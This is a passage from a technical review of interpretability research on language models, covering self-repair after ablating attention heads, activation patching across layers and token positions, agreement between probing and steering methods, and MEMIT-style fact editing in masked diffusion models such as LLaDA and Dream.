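The Chinchilla result also counts against Wang and colleagues' early suggestion that backup heads result from dropout, since Chinchilla 7B was trained without it. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which encourages redundancy.

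Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on general text, rather than whole layers on factual prompts, in several families of models. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the logit of the right token rose when they removed a head that had been supporting it. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

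### Normalization, suppression and takeover

One cause needs no other component to do anything. Just before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the vector's length, an operation called LayerNorm. Removing a head's output usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If *S* is the divisor before ablation and *S′* the divisor afterwards, then

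*change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect*

If the original logit is 15 and the ratio *S/S′* is 1.02, removing the earlier head with a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in the divisor can therefore produce nearly all of the self-repair in the earlier example. Across many layers, Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they consider this only a rough guide.

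A second cause of self-repair is that later components partly cancel what earlier ones write. If one component adds 0.5 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.35 in response, the net effect is 0.15. Deleting the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.15. Rushing and Nanda traced some of this to individual neurons. For one head in Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens where self-repair was strongest.

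McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) showed in *Copy Suppression* that the negative name mover L10H7 works similarly, lowering a token's logit when earlier layers already predict that token and it has occurred in the text. After "All's fair in love and", this makes a second "love" less likely and "war" more likely. The mechanism accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on web text. In the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary" and L10H7 lowers that token's logit, so L10H7 has less to suppress without the name movers. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change in later heads' contributions to the logit difference.

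The backup heads, by contrast, attend to the name more and copy it when the name movers are ablated. In the intact model, the name movers' output reduces that attention. This looks like a real takeover, though "backup" describes the heads' role only on this task. Rushing and Nanda report that the same heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. The heads also began copying names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

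Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do such a job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. They don't think this is true of every head. In their experience, heads that attend to the previous token or continue repeated phrases don't seem to have replacements.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree that self-repair is too varied for one explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they argue that the components that appear to react to an ablation were already opposing the ablated signal, in proportion to its strength. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only the intact and ablated states, so they varied the signal's strength.

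Their main experiments used four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and a prompt that asks whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the claimed fact. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and 2 on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". (The statements and numbers are invented.) The midpoint, 4, carries no information about which statement the model is reading. Ahmad and colleagues put every possible activation on a scale called the dose, λ:

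*λ = 2 × (midpoint − activation) / (partner's activation − own activation)*

A neuron's normal activation gives λ = +1, the midpoint gives 0, and the partner's activation gives −1, which reverses the signal. Many ablation studies set the neuron to zero instead. On the true statement, this gives λ = 2 × (4 − 0) / (2 − 6) = −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength. On the false statement, it gives λ = 2 × (4 − 0) / (6 − 2) = +2, which doubles the signal without reversing it. Replacing the activation with its average over a balanced dataset generally gives a λ of about zero, but λ can still be large for a pair whose two activations are close together. In these models, λ from this kind of ablation reached 5.1 in absolute value.

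To find the source of the signal, Ahmad and colleagues first scanned the weights for neurons and other small units whose output makes words about truth and falsity, such as "true", "wrong" or "lie", more or less likely. One neuron in Llama, and two in each of the other three models, reliably supported the right verdict on both true and false statements. They call these neurons the core. Replacing the core's activation with its partner's reduced the whole model's effect on the verdict by 52.7% to 56.6%, depending on the model.

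They describe this as the core carrying about half of the effect, but the swap reverses the core's signal rather than removing it. If the core alone determined the verdict, the swap would turn every right answer into an equally confident wrong one, a reduction of 200%. The measured reductions are a little over a quarter of that. One or two neurons are still remarkably important, but most of what determines the verdict is outside them.

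They then varied the dose to the core and measured how much each later unit supported the right verdict. A straight line described the results fairly well:

*E(λ) = own + γλ*

*E* is the unit's contribution at a given dose, and *own* is its contribution at a dose of zero, where the core is at the midpoint. The slope, γ, measures how the contribution depends on the core's signal. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay. For one Gemma neuron on true statements, *own* is −0.33 and γ is −0.73. At a dose of +1, which is the intact model, the neuron contributes −0.33 − 0.73 = −1.06, so it opposes the right verdict. At −1 it contributes +0.40, because it still opposes the core and the core's signal now favors the wrong verdict.

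Of the 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had no detectable slope and six narrowly failed the test. So most of the selected units depend on the core, but their responses aren't necessarily straight lines, because the test concerned only the slope. Doses of +½ and −½, which the researchers left out when fitting the lines, give better evidence about shape. The lines predicted 65% to 91% of the variation at those doses, but curves through the same three fitted points had only about a sixth of the squared error. The response is therefore smooth and roughly proportional, but beyond a full reversal it levels off and is no longer proportional.

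### Counterweights and backups

The difference between a counterweight and a backup matters to anyone trying to remove a capability. In two hypothetical models, the core adds 3 to the logit difference at full strength. In the first, a counterweight subtracts two thirds of whatever the core adds. In the second, a backup adds 2 only when the core's signal is gone.

| Core signal | Total with a counterweight | Total with a backup that switches on |
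|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Half | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 |
| None | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Deleting the core lowers the output by 1 in both models, and self-repair by Rushing and Nanda's formula is 2 in both. The models differ when the signal is halved, which lowers the output by 0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second. Deleting the core also removes the first model's only source of the answer, while the second model still has one. A developer would therefore have to find and remove another component only in the second model, as in the earlier toy example where either of two components was enough.

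Ahmad and colleagues applied their method to the indirect-object circuit, using L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where a change to the core can reach them. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative slopes. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Five of the seven were backup name movers. Of the other three heads, two hardly responded, and L11H10 had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers controlled L10H7 along with the core.

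They conclude that the backup Wang and colleagues reported is the release of a connection that was already active. For L10H7, this is convincing and agrees with McDougall and colleagues' findings. For the backup heads, the slopes don't fully support the conclusion. A negative slope shows that a head supports the answer more as the core's signal weakens, but not that the head opposed the answer to begin with. A head with an *own* of 0.5 and a γ of −0.3 adds 0.2 in the intact model and 0.5 when the core is at the midpoint. Such a head fits the law perfectly but could still supply the answer by itself.

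*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the backup heads are of this kind. When the researchers removed the three name movers, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, and the backup heads' combined direct contribution rose from +0.57 to +1.68. If the backup heads had merely stopped opposing the answer, their contribution would have started below zero and risen towards it. When the researchers held the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

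Gong and colleagues call the backup heads "dormant", which is too strong for a group that already contributed +0.57. The backup heads' response also grew gradually as the researchers removed more name movers. So Ahmad and colleagues seem to be right that the response is graded, and Gong and colleagues that these heads take over part of the job. The two studies' numbers aren't directly comparable, because one varied two name movers and measured total effects, while the other removed three and measured direct contributions.

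Gong and colleagues find backup heads without knowing them in advance by measuring the effect of ablating each head, first in the intact model and then with the name movers removed, and ranking the heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best standard method for estimating each head's importance in the intact model reached 66.5%. A ranking based on which heads are active together reached 93% without removing the name movers, but ablating the heads it picked reproduced the effect of ablating the known backup heads much less closely. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backup heads, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

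Both accounts need testing in other settings. In models other than GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues studied only verdicts on short factual statements. They also chose units for their readable vocabulary, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about networks in general. Gong and colleagues tested their ranking on other groups of heads by comparing it with a separate measure of how much each head offset the loss. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but weak, averaging 0.12.

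### Previous-token attention across several heads

In the indirect-object circuit, one head can take over another's job. Several heads can also share a job from the start. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found an example of this in a small, four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

In this model L1H1 looks like a standard previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the preceding token, and a researcher studying one head at a time would probably look no further. Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, the kind of matrix ROME adds to edit a fact. They trained these pieces so that the model needs only a few on any input, and so that removing any combination of the others changes the output as little as possible. On average the model needed 205 of about 10,000 pieces at each token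 position. A piece can extend over all the heads in a layer.

A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each available position. Bushnaq and colleagues found one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix that interact most strongly when the two positions are close together. Both were in use on more than 96% of tokens. Their largest weights were in head L1H1, but they also had substantial weights in other heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

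A comparison of the heads' weights weakly suggested that they collect mostly different information from the previous token. If so, deleting L1H1 would remove only some of what the model collects. L1H1 also attends to punctuation and line breaks. This attention comes from the same query piece combined with another key piece, and it again appears in most of the layer's heads.

Previous-token attention is therefore scattered when analyzed by head, but compact when analyzed by pieces of weight matrices. This conclusion depends on the decomposition, which is only approximate. When Bushnaq and colleagues randomly weakened the pieces that each input supposedly didn't need, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. Removing the most harmful combination of supposedly unneeded pieces they could find destroyed the model's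 output. The ablation of the query piece is stronger evidence, because it changed the attention patterns just as the decomposition predicted.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons have one main job. Even if he is right, several neurons can share the same job. In Gemma, for instance, Ahmad and colleagues found two core neurons, in layers 28 and 33, that both support the true-or-false verdict. A researcher could correctly identify one as a neuron for that verdict and delete it, but the other would remain.

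## Following one answer across token positions and layers

Several heads or neurons can perform the same function in parallel. But when a model has to work out an answer, its components carry out different steps in sequence, often at different tokens, so whether patching a layer changes the answer depends on which token the researcher patches.

### Two days after Monday

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, on questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" The model got 92% right when the number was seven or less. It produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, so information about the number and the starting day has to travel there from the tokens where they appear. The researchers followed both by patching the whole residual stream at one token and one layer at a time, using 4,096 pairs of prompts.

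In one pair, they patched the last token from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday". The result depends on what has reached that token by the patched layer:

| What the last token holds | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| Neither the number nor the day | Tuesday (Thursday + 5) |
| The number only | Saturday (Thursday + 2) |
| The finished answer | Wednesday (Monday + 2) |

At layer 15, the model combined the new number with the old day in 81% of pairs, as in the Saturday row. The patch brought over "two", which the model then added to the Thursday it already had. The patch can't have copied a finished answer, because Saturday isn't the right answer to either prompt. From about layer 18, patching the last token brought over the finished answer instead.

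This pair is ambiguous, because the answer would also be Saturday if the patch had carried over the day instead of the number (Monday + 5). But most pairs distinguish the two cases. For example, patching "two days after Monday" into "three days after Friday" should give Sunday if the patch carries over the number and Thursday if it carries over the day.

Patching the starting day's own token changes the answer in the early layers but stops working after about layer 17. Feucht and colleagues infer that an attention head in layer 18 copies the day to the last token. Patching before that layer changes what the head copies, but after the copy, the model no longer uses the vector at the day's own token for this answer. Probes still find the day there in later layers, even though it no longer has an effect.

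The number reaches the last token before the day does, so patching the whole residual stream there can't swap the day alone. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a small set of directions in the stream so that patching only along them changes one chosen variable. Just before the layer-18 MLP, patching along eight directions swapped the day as predicted in 98.7% of test pairs, and patching along another eight swapped the number in 98.5%. Just after that MLP, patching along eight directions swapped the finished answer in 98.3%. The addition therefore happens largely in this MLP.

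Earlier research had found that language models arrange the vectors for weekdays in a circle. At the last token, probes can't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after patching shows that the answer is there, so a probe alone would have suggested a later layer. Llama seems to add ordinary numbers first and convert the sum to a day or month afterwards, rather than add by moving around the circle, as the earlier research had suggested. When the researchers patched from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to output 14, which is 6 + 8. Patches of this kind gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. The numbering of weekdays is less clear, since one experiment worked best with Monday as 5 and another with Monday as 2.

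### Choosing among 5,651 codes

A model that reasons in writing may settle on an answer well before writing it. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) studied this in Qwen3-14B, which read hospital discharge summaries and assigned diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. A code such as N18.9 starts with a letter for a broad clinical area, and the paper analyzed the model's choice of that letter.

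To find out when the model could already give the letter, Saha Roy cut off its reasoning at earlier and earlier points, appended "So the code here is", and measured the margin, the log-odds of the letter the model had originally written against all other letters. A margin of 2, or odds of about 7 to 1, counted as decisive. For 36% of the 2,064 codes examined, the margin became decisive during the reasoning written since the previous code, typically seven tokens before the letter. In another 29%, the letter carried over from an earlier code, and in 32% the appended words never elicited it. The comparison of heads therefore covers only a minority of the choices.

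Saha Roy ranked the model's 1,600 attention heads once by their effect over the 64 reasoning tokens ending where the margin becomes decisive, and once by their effect where the model writes the code. Saha Roy then ablated the top 16 heads from each ranking, either only over the reasoning tokens or only at the appended prompt. The table shows the share of the margin each ablation removed. A share above 1 means the model no longer favoured the original letter.

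| Heads ablated | Over the reasoning tokens | At the appended prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Top 16 for the reasoning | 1.32 | 0.48 |
| Top 16 for writing the code | 0.16 | 1.01 |

A researcher who tested only the appended prompt would have rated the code-writing heads about twice as important as the reasoning heads, even though they had an eighth of the reasoning heads' effect over the reasoning tokens.

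Saha Roy describes this split as one by position, "not by disjoint heads". Some heads do contribute at both positions. L24H19, which ranks first for the reasoning, has about half of its total effect at the appended prompt, where it ranks twelfth. But a head's importance depends on the position, and the leading heads change with it. The reasoning and code-writing rankings share none of their top eight heads and only nine of their top 40. Most of the leading reasoning heads are in layers 12 to 23, and nearly all of the leading code-writing heads are in later layers.

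Extracting the letter early doesn't show that the model's choice is already fixed. Saha Roy ablated the 16 reasoning heads over the 64 tokens, then fed the model the rest of its original reasoning up to the code. The margin at the code fell by a median of only 0.84, compared with 4.46 at the appended prompt, and 4% of the choices changed. When the ablation continued to the code, the margin fell by 4.50. The model had evidently recomputed the letter from the surrounding text, with help from the same heads at later tokens. This resembles self-repair, except that the replacement comes from other positions. The test may understate the importance of the early computation, because the original reasoning was generated with those heads intact, and the model might have written something else without them.

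### The range of layers in which a patch works

In the weekday task, patching the source of the information works at layers before the information leaves, and patching its destination works at layers after it arrives. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) measured the range of layers where patching a destination works in Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers.

Each prompt contained a table assigning symbols to four languages, a passage in one of them, and the question of which symbol matched the passage's language. Mazaheri replaced the residual stream at the last twelve tokens with activations from a prompt whose passage was in another language. If the patch transferred only the language, the model should look it up in the original table and give a symbol that appeared nowhere in the other prompt. As with Saturday, that answer would show that the model had computed something with the patched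 value. The score was how often the model gave this symbol minus how often, on average, it gave each of the other wrong symbols.

Patches at layer 33 or below had no detectable effect. The score was 0.113 at layer 36 and between 0.227 and 0.400 at layers 39 to 45. It stayed above zero in later layers, but by layer 48 the model gave the original correct answer only 19% of the time, down from 92% without a patch. Mazaheri takes this drop as a sign that late patches replace the whole computation, and treats only layers 36 to 42 as interpretable. The upper end of that range is less certain than the lower end, because a perfect swap of the language would also stop the model from giving the original answer.

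After a patch at layer 33, the lower limit, the transferred language had disappeared by the later layers where Mazaheri looked for it. About half of it survived after a patch at layer 36, and nearly all of it did from layer 39 on. Later attention layers most likely attend to the passage again and restore its real language, much as the coding model recomputed its letter. Mazaheri did not test this by blocking access to the passage, and the later layers might instead overwrite the patched value without using the passage.

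The only interpretable layer in gemma-4-31B, a model from another family, was 37 of 62. That is 60% of the way through, within Qwen's range of 56% to 66%. The score also depended on how many tokens were patched. In Qwen, patching only the final token gave 0.025, which was within the noise, while patching all twelve in the same comparison gave 0.338.

Even within this range, Mazaheri could not find a set of components that accounted for the effect. Patching the residual stream at layer 42 gave a score of 0.425, but patching all 14 attention and MLP outputs in layers 36 to 42 gave only 0.025. The earlier layers' contributions weren't enough by themselves, since patching the stream at layer 33 had no effect. The early contents and the later outputs may be useful only in combination, or the 14 patched outputs may have clashed with the unpatched stream around them. In either case, the range shows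 when the stream contains a usable value, but not which components produce it.

### Equal readouts with unequal effects

Mazaheri also used a Jacobian lens to measure how visible each language was inside the model. The lens takes the vector at one layer, applies an average linear approximation of the remaining layers, and ranks the vocabulary by how strongly the result favours each token. If a patch transfers Japanese, the word "Japanese" should rise in this ranking.

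At layer 39, Mazaheri patched the whole residual stream, the attention output alone, or the output of one attention head. All three patches improved the rank of the new language's name by similar amounts, roughly 40- to 70-fold (1.63 to 1.83 powers of ten), but their effects on the answer differed much more. Patching the residual stream raised the logit of the predicted symbol relative to the other wrong symbols by 2.56, while the other two patches raised it by 0.44 and 0.35. Across the same 80 pairs of prompts, patching the residual stream switched the answer to the predicted symbol 29 times, patching the attention output did so once, and patching the single head never did.

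A researcher who looked only at the lens would have concluded that one attention head did almost everything the stream did. The lens correctly detected that the language was present, but it was a poor guide to how much the answer would change. This may be partly because the lens measures only some of what affects the answer. When Mazaheri removed the lens's direction for the new language from the patched stream, the number of switched answers fell by 19% to 46%, so more than half of the effect came from something else in the stream.

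The lens can also miss differences in visibility. One common score, percentile rank, is nearly the same for the first and 25th tokens in a vocabulary of 248,320. On that score, the patching effect at layer 39 was 1.1 to 2.7 times the largest effect at any layer below the range, and might have been no larger. On the logarithmic score, it was 25 to 38 times as large.

### When methods agree

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used five methods to find where Qwen3-4B represents its preference between sooner and later rewards. Four methods targeted the preference itself: linear probes, activation patching, and two versions of gradient-based attribution, which estimates the effects of patching without running every patch. All four pointed to layers 17 to 35. The fifth applied patching to a related task, distinguishing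 short time horizons from long ones. The researchers also steered the model by adding a vector to the residual stream to make it favour one option.

| Method | Where it points most strongly |
|---|---|
| Probes | Layer 26, with 99.2% accuracy |
| Gradient-based attribution | Layer 24 attention, then MLPs in layers 31–35 |
| Patching, preference task | Layer 24 attention, then the MLPs in layers 35 and 31 |
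| Patching, horizon task | Attention in layers 24 and 21, MLPs in layers 8–11 |
| Steering | Layers 19–22 |

Agreement on layers 17 to 35 is weak evidence because the range covers 19 of the model's 36 layers. Four layers chosen at random would all fall within it about 8% of the time. The range also isn't specific to time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained probes for an unrelated property, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, and these reached about 95% accuracy throughout layers 19 to 31, so a probe for almost anything the model represents might do well there.

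The agreement on layer 24's attention is more informative, since all four methods other than probing singled it out from 72 attention and MLP blocks. But attribution is an approximation of patching, so their agreement mostly confirms that the approximation worked. It worked poorly at first in Saha Roy's study, because a programming error made attribution ignore each head's effects through later attention layers. In a check on ten choices, the correlation between attribution's estimates and exact ablation effects was 0.36 with the error and 0.84 without it.

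Probing and steering can work best at different layers without contradicting each other, because steering changes the input to later layers, while a probe reads what earlier layers have produced. If layer 24's attention assembles the preference, steering should work best just before it and probing just after it, which is roughly what the researchers found. The same reasoning reconciles the different layers in the weekday task, where the number arrives at layer 15, the answer appears at layer 18 and the circle appears at layer 22 or later. For time preference, this explanation is untested. One test would be to steer at layer 22 while holding layer 24's attention output at its unsteered value. If the explanation is right, most of the steering effect should disappear.

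Before comparing two methods, researchers also need to check that each gives consistent results when repeated. On a second task, tracking objects as they swapped places, Mazaheri ran one patching experiment four times with different random pairings of prompts. The number of components with a significant effect was 21, 19, 15 and 23 out of 42, and only 14 were significant every time. Of the 12 components whose significance varied between runs, ten were single attention heads, while the results for the residual stream and whole attention blocks were consistent. The heads that two studies identify in the same layer may therefore differ only because the studies used different prompts.

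The best evidence that the methods agree comes from using a location found by one to predict the result of another. Feucht and colleagues used patching on ordinary sums to find the directions that carry the total, then picked the 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP whose output weights pointed most strongly along them. Although this selection didn't involve weekdays, setting those neurons to zero lowered accuracy on the weekday questions from 92% to 41%. Keeping them and zeroing the layer's other neurons, more than 99% of the layer, left accuracy at 90%. On a reworded version of the question, zeroing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy from 95% to 50%. The same neurons therefore matter for another task and another wording, but accuracy without them stayed well above the 14% expected from guessing, so something outside them also helps the model find the right day.

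## Editing a fact in a model that fills in masked text

GPT-J, Llama and Qwen generate text from left to right, one token at a time. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes. An edit to such a model has to work in every pass, including those in which part of the answer is already visible. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Haewon Park and Yohan Jo found that the best place to edit a fact is about the same in both kinds of model. But in masked models, an edit there often fails if the new answer is longer than one token.

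### Writing by filling in blanks

In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 2.3 trillion tokens of text. For each training passage, they drew a masking rate between 0 and 1, replaced tokens at random at that rate with a mask token, and trained the model to predict the missing tokens. Attention works in both directions, so a token's vector can depend on later tokens.

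To answer a prompt, LLaDA starts with a block of mask tokens, whose length the user chooses, and repeats three operations:

1. Predict a token for every masked position in one forward pass.
2. Keep the predictions with the highest confidence.
3. Mask the other positions again.

Each round is a denoising step, and every step uses the same weights.

Park and Jo compared LLaDA with Llama-3-8B, a left-to-right model of the same size and depth. Their second pair, Dream and Qwen2.5-7B, is even closer because Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5-7B's weights and trained the model on 580 billion tokens to fill in masks (*Dream 7B*, 2025).

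### The same site, less sharply defined

Park and Jo ran causal tracing on facts that each model already got right. For LLaDA and Dream, they put eight mask tokens after the prompt and measured the probability of the right answer at the first mask. In all four models, restoring MLP outputs in the early to middle layers had a strong effect at the subject's last token. The result could have differed for LLaDA and Dream, because the vector of any token in a name can reflect the whole name in those models, while only the last token's can in a left-to-right model.

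The effect was weaker in the masked models, even for facts that both models in a pair recalled with similar confidence. Among facts with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, for example, restoration recovered up to 78% of the lost probability in Llama and 14% in LLaDA. Recall in the masked models therefore seems to be spread over more layers and positions.

To find the best layers to edit, Park and Jo applied MEMIT to four neighbouring layers at a time and moved this window through the network. In LLaDA, editing success rose and fell with the tracing effect, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. Both correlations compare averages across layers, so the high one doesn't conflict with Hase and colleagues' result about individual facts. Neighbouring windows also share three of their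 four layers, which smooths both curves and makes a high correlation more likely.

The models share a general region, but the best layers to edit within it differ. They were layers 4 to 7 in the masked models LLaDA and Dream, 1 to 4 in Llama and 7 to 10 in Qwen. The best token position was more consistent, with edits working best at the subject's last token in LLaDA, Dream and three other masked models. In DiffuGPT-m, one of those three, tracing identified the subject's first token instead, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token.

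All this tracing used a single forward pass over a fully masked, one-token answer, so it can't show whether the same components matter once part of an answer is visible. Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TimeROME-DLM*, traced LLaDA over eight denoising steps and concluded that the site known from left-to-right models disappears. Restoring the residual stream had its largest effect in layers 8 to 19 at the second and third steps, while restoring MLP outputs had much less effect. This is weak evidence against Park and Jo's site, because the trace averages only eight facts and restored one layer at a time, whereas Park and Jo restored ten together. Restoring a single layer's MLP output has little effect in left-to-right models too.

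Yao and colleagues also found that the effect of an intervention depends on how many steps it covers. Their editing method adds a vector to the residual stream during generation, without changing the weights. Adding it only at the third step lowered the log-probability of the unwanted answers by 32 nats (units of natural logarithm), compared with 83 when they added it at every step. The every-step setting also lowered the log-probability of answers that the model should have kept, by 54 nats. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), an analysis of another text diffusion model, lists patching across denoising steps as an open question and calls it plausible that some components specialize in early steps and others in late ones.

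### "Inter Miami" in two steps

An edit to the weights acts at every step, but its effect may differ between steps. Suppose a researcher wants the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for" to produce "Inter Miami" instead of "FC Barcelona". MEMIT starts by searching for a vector that makes the new answer likely. In a left-to-right model, the search scores "Inter" after the prompt and "Miami" after the prompt plus "Inter". These are the same two contexts the model will have when it generates the answer.

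For the masked models, Park and Jo put two mask tokens after the prompt and scored both words from that one input. Generation then goes as follows, if the model is more confident about the first word:

| Step | Answer in the input | Still to predict | Part of the search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two masks | "Inter" and "Miami" | Yes |
| 2 | "Inter" and one mask | "Miami" | No |

At step 1 the model may predict both words correctly, but it keeps only "Inter" and masks the second position again. At step 2 it has to predict "Miami" from an input that the search never used. The visible "Inter" could make "Milan" more likely. Because attention runs in both directions, "Inter" could also change the vector at "Messi" that the edited weights respond to.

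Park and Jo tested for this directly in LLaDA, using KAMEL, a set of facts with answers of different lengths. They selected edits after which LLaDA predicted every token of the new answer correctly when all of them were masked, and then revealed the first token. At least one of the remaining predictions became wrong in 33% of two-token answers, 35% of three-token answers and 53% of four-token answers. The revealed token was always correct, so these errors can't come from an earlier mistake. Errors were less common when two tokens were revealed, occurring in about 19% of both three-token and four-token answers.

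Failures in ordinary generation often looked similar. When the new answer was "trance", which LLaDA splits into "tr" and "ance", it sometimes wrote "dance" or "trit". For every answer length above one token, most failed outputs had at least one correct token in the right place.

### Success by answer length

This problem is hard to see on CounterFact because about 98% of its new answers are a single token for LLaDA. Park and Jo edited 200 KAMEL facts at each answer length, using the same facts for both models in a pair. The table shows how often the edited model wrote the complete new answer. The repaired rows come from a changed version of the search.

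| Model | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (left to right) | 98% | 95% | 92% | 89% |
| LLaDA (masked) | 92% | 60% | 33% | 27% |
| LLaDA, repaired | – | 87% | 76% | 73% |
| Qwen (left to right) | 100% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Dream (masked) | 97% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| Dream, repaired | – | 99% | 90% | 80% |

The drop is too large to be explained only by longer answers giving a model more chances to go wrong. If LLaDA got each token right 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete 72% of the four-token answers. Without the repair, it completed 27%. Three other pairs of models showed the same pattern. From one-token to four-token answers, the left-to-right models lost 9 to 18 percentage points and the masked models lost 47 to 73.

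A longer output and more denoising steps do not by themselves break an edit. On CounterFact, Park and Jo gave the models 8, 16 or 32 mask tokens and an equal number of steps. LLaDA produced the new answer in 82% to 86% of cases, compared with 91% when the number of masks matched the answer. Dream produced it in 93% to 95%, compared with 97%. The figures for longer outputs may be slightly too high, because an edit counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the text. Still, the edits worked at lengths and step counts that the search had not included. Nearly all of them had one-token answers, so the model never had to complete an answer that was already partly revealed.

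### Adding the intermediate states

Park and Jo's repair changes only the search for the new vector. At each step, they reveal a random selection of the answer's tokens and score the model on the rest. For "Inter Miami", the input sometimes contains two masks, sometimes "Inter" and a mask, and sometimes a mask and "Miami". Random selection worked better than revealing tokens from left to right or in order of the model's confidence. On three-token answers in LLaDA, the success rates were 76%, 58.5% and 61.5%, respectively.

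The repaired search also ran longer, taking four times as many steps for LLaDA. When Park and Jo used the extra steps but kept the answer fully masked, success on four-token answers rose only from 27% to 39%, so most of the rise to 73% came from the added states. It is less clear how much the added states helped Dream, because its search also ran twice as long and had a looser limit on the size of the vector, and Park and Jo reported this control only for LLaDA.

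They attribute the original failure to the mismatch between the fully masked search and the partly revealed states of generation. Another of their results suggests this is only part of the explanation. They let LLaDA reveal the whole answer in one step, so that every prediction came from the fully masked state used in the search. The unrepaired edits succeeded on 40% of three-token answers and 31% of four-token answers, hardly better than the 33% and 27% with one token per step. Most of these answers were therefore already wrong in the fully masked state. The repair raised the one-step figures to 78% and 72%. One-step generation has no partly revealed states, so the repair must also have improved the edit in the fully masked state, perhaps because the remaining tokens are easier to fit when part of the answer is visible.

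The edited layers and the rule for changing the weights stayed the same throughout, so the editing site transferred from left-to-right models to masked ones. But an edit fitted to one state of the masked text did not reliably produce the whole answer, and filling in the first token correctly could lead the model to get the rest wrong. With AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT that restricts the weight change to protect other knowledge, the same repair raised LLaDA's success on four-token answers from 34% to 91%, so this isn't a fixed limit of masked models.

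### Reworded and reversed questions

Even after the repair, MEMIT's edits with four-token answers worked on only 36% of paraphrased prompts in LLaDA and 60% in Dream. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) offer a reason in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*. They traced LLaDA by masking the subject instead of adding noise to it. Restoring the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 at the subject recovered 78% of the lost probability, restoring the attention output of layer 0 recovered 24%, and restoring both recovered 94%.

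Guo and colleagues then let the subject's tokens in layer 0 attend only to the words for the relation, such as "plays for", which preserved 84% of that layer's attention effect. The MLPs therefore receive a mixture of "Messi" and "plays for". In a left-to-right model, the vector at "Messi" can't contain anything about later words. The two kinds of model recall facts at a similar site, but the input to that site differs, and in LLaDA it changes with the wording of the question.

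An edit fitted to one wording of a fact may have only a weak effect when the fact is worded differently. Guo and colleagues also fitted the edit to versions of the statement with part of the relation masked. On CounterFact paraphrases, the share of cases in which the new answer was more likely than the old one rose from 54% to 68% in LLaDA and from 72% to 99% in Dream.

Reversed questions, which give the new object and ask for the subject, needed a separate edit. After an ordinary edit, LLaDA preferred the correct subject 22.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as with no edit. Adding an edit for the reverse direction in the same MLP raised this to 42%, and including partly masked wordings raised it to 63%.

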